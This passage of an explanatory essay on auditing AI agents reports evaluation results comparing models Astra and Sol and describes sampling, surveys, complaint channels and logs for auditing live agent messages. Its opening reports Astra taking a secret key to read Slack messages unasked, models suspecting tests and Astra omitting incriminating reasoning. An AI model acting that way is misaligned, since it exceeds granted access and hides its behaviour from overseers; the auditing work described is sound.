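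This is a good reason to discount such results, but it doesn't undermine some of the evidence for Astra's improvement. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

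In 9.6% of the replayed tasks, Astra expressed suspicion that it was being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

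Suspecting that a test is simulated can also make an agent look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's hacking challenges might be simulated, and AISI couldn't tell how much this influenced Astra's attacks. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly recognises as fake, AISI's results are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real people.

An auditor can run the same task in more and less realistic versions. If the agent oversteps much less when the test is obvious, the obvious version poorly predicts its behavior in real use. The auditor should also measure how realistic the simulations are. OpenAI had a model compare each simulated run with the original and pick the real one. It mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

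### Auditing live use

An auditor can learn how strangers react only by examining what happens after an agent starts sending real messages. The simplest way is to read a sample of those messages, but a random sample will contain few of the most important ones. Suppose a firm's agent sends 5,000 messages a month, including 100 final demands. A random sample of 200 would include only about four demands. The auditor would do better to read all 100 demands and 100 of the 4,900 routine messages.

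The auditor then has to weight the results. Suppose the sample contains five wrongful demands and one bad routine message. Those six are 3% of the sample, but each sampled routine message represents 49 routine messages, including itself. The estimate for the whole month is therefore 5 + 49 = 54 bad messages, or about 1.1%. This estimate is very uncertain because the 49 comes from a single message. The true number of bad routine messages could be anywhere from one to about 270.

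The sample should also include letters that the agent decided not to send. Otherwise, an agent that ignores half the overdue invoices will look more careful than one that deals with them all. To estimate how many of the agent's questions were needless, the auditor can show the owner some of them, along with the records the agent had at the time, and ask which questions were worth asking.

Because a letter's text doesn't show its effects, the auditor should also contact some recipients. Many won't reply. If 40 of 100 customers answer and four say that a wrongful demand cost them money, the true number of the 100 who lost money could be from four to 64. A follow-up is also one more unsolicited message, so it should be short and come from a person.

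Strangers need a way to complain without waiting to be asked. Each message should say that an agent sent it and give an address where a person will read the reply. The firm also has to check that address often, or complaints will sit unread, as OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach did.

An auditor can't get the rate of harm from complaints alone, but can estimate it by comparing them with the follow-up survey. Suppose the survey finds eight harmed customers, two of whom had already complained. That means about a quarter of harmed customers complain, so ten complaints in a month would suggest about 40 harmed customers. The real number is probably higher, because people who answer surveys are likely to be the kind who complain.

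To find out why a message went wrong, the auditor needs a log that links the message to its authorisation. The log should contain the exact text, the instruction that allowed it, any approval, with the approver's name, and the records behind the message, which the firm needs for corrections anyway. The software should write this log, not the agent. Mittal and colleagues similarly recommend showing users evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short replays. They also propose that platforms share privacy-protecting "delegation traces", which would pair what a user expected with what the agent did.

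Suppose a customer complains in June about a final demand from April. If the log shows that the owner approved the letter while the bank feed was down, the firm should fix the feed and check other letters from the same week. If the owner had asked only for friendly reminders, the agent overstepped, and the developer needs to know. If no instruction in the log covers the letter, the auditor should count it as unauthorised, even if the customer had paid without complaining.
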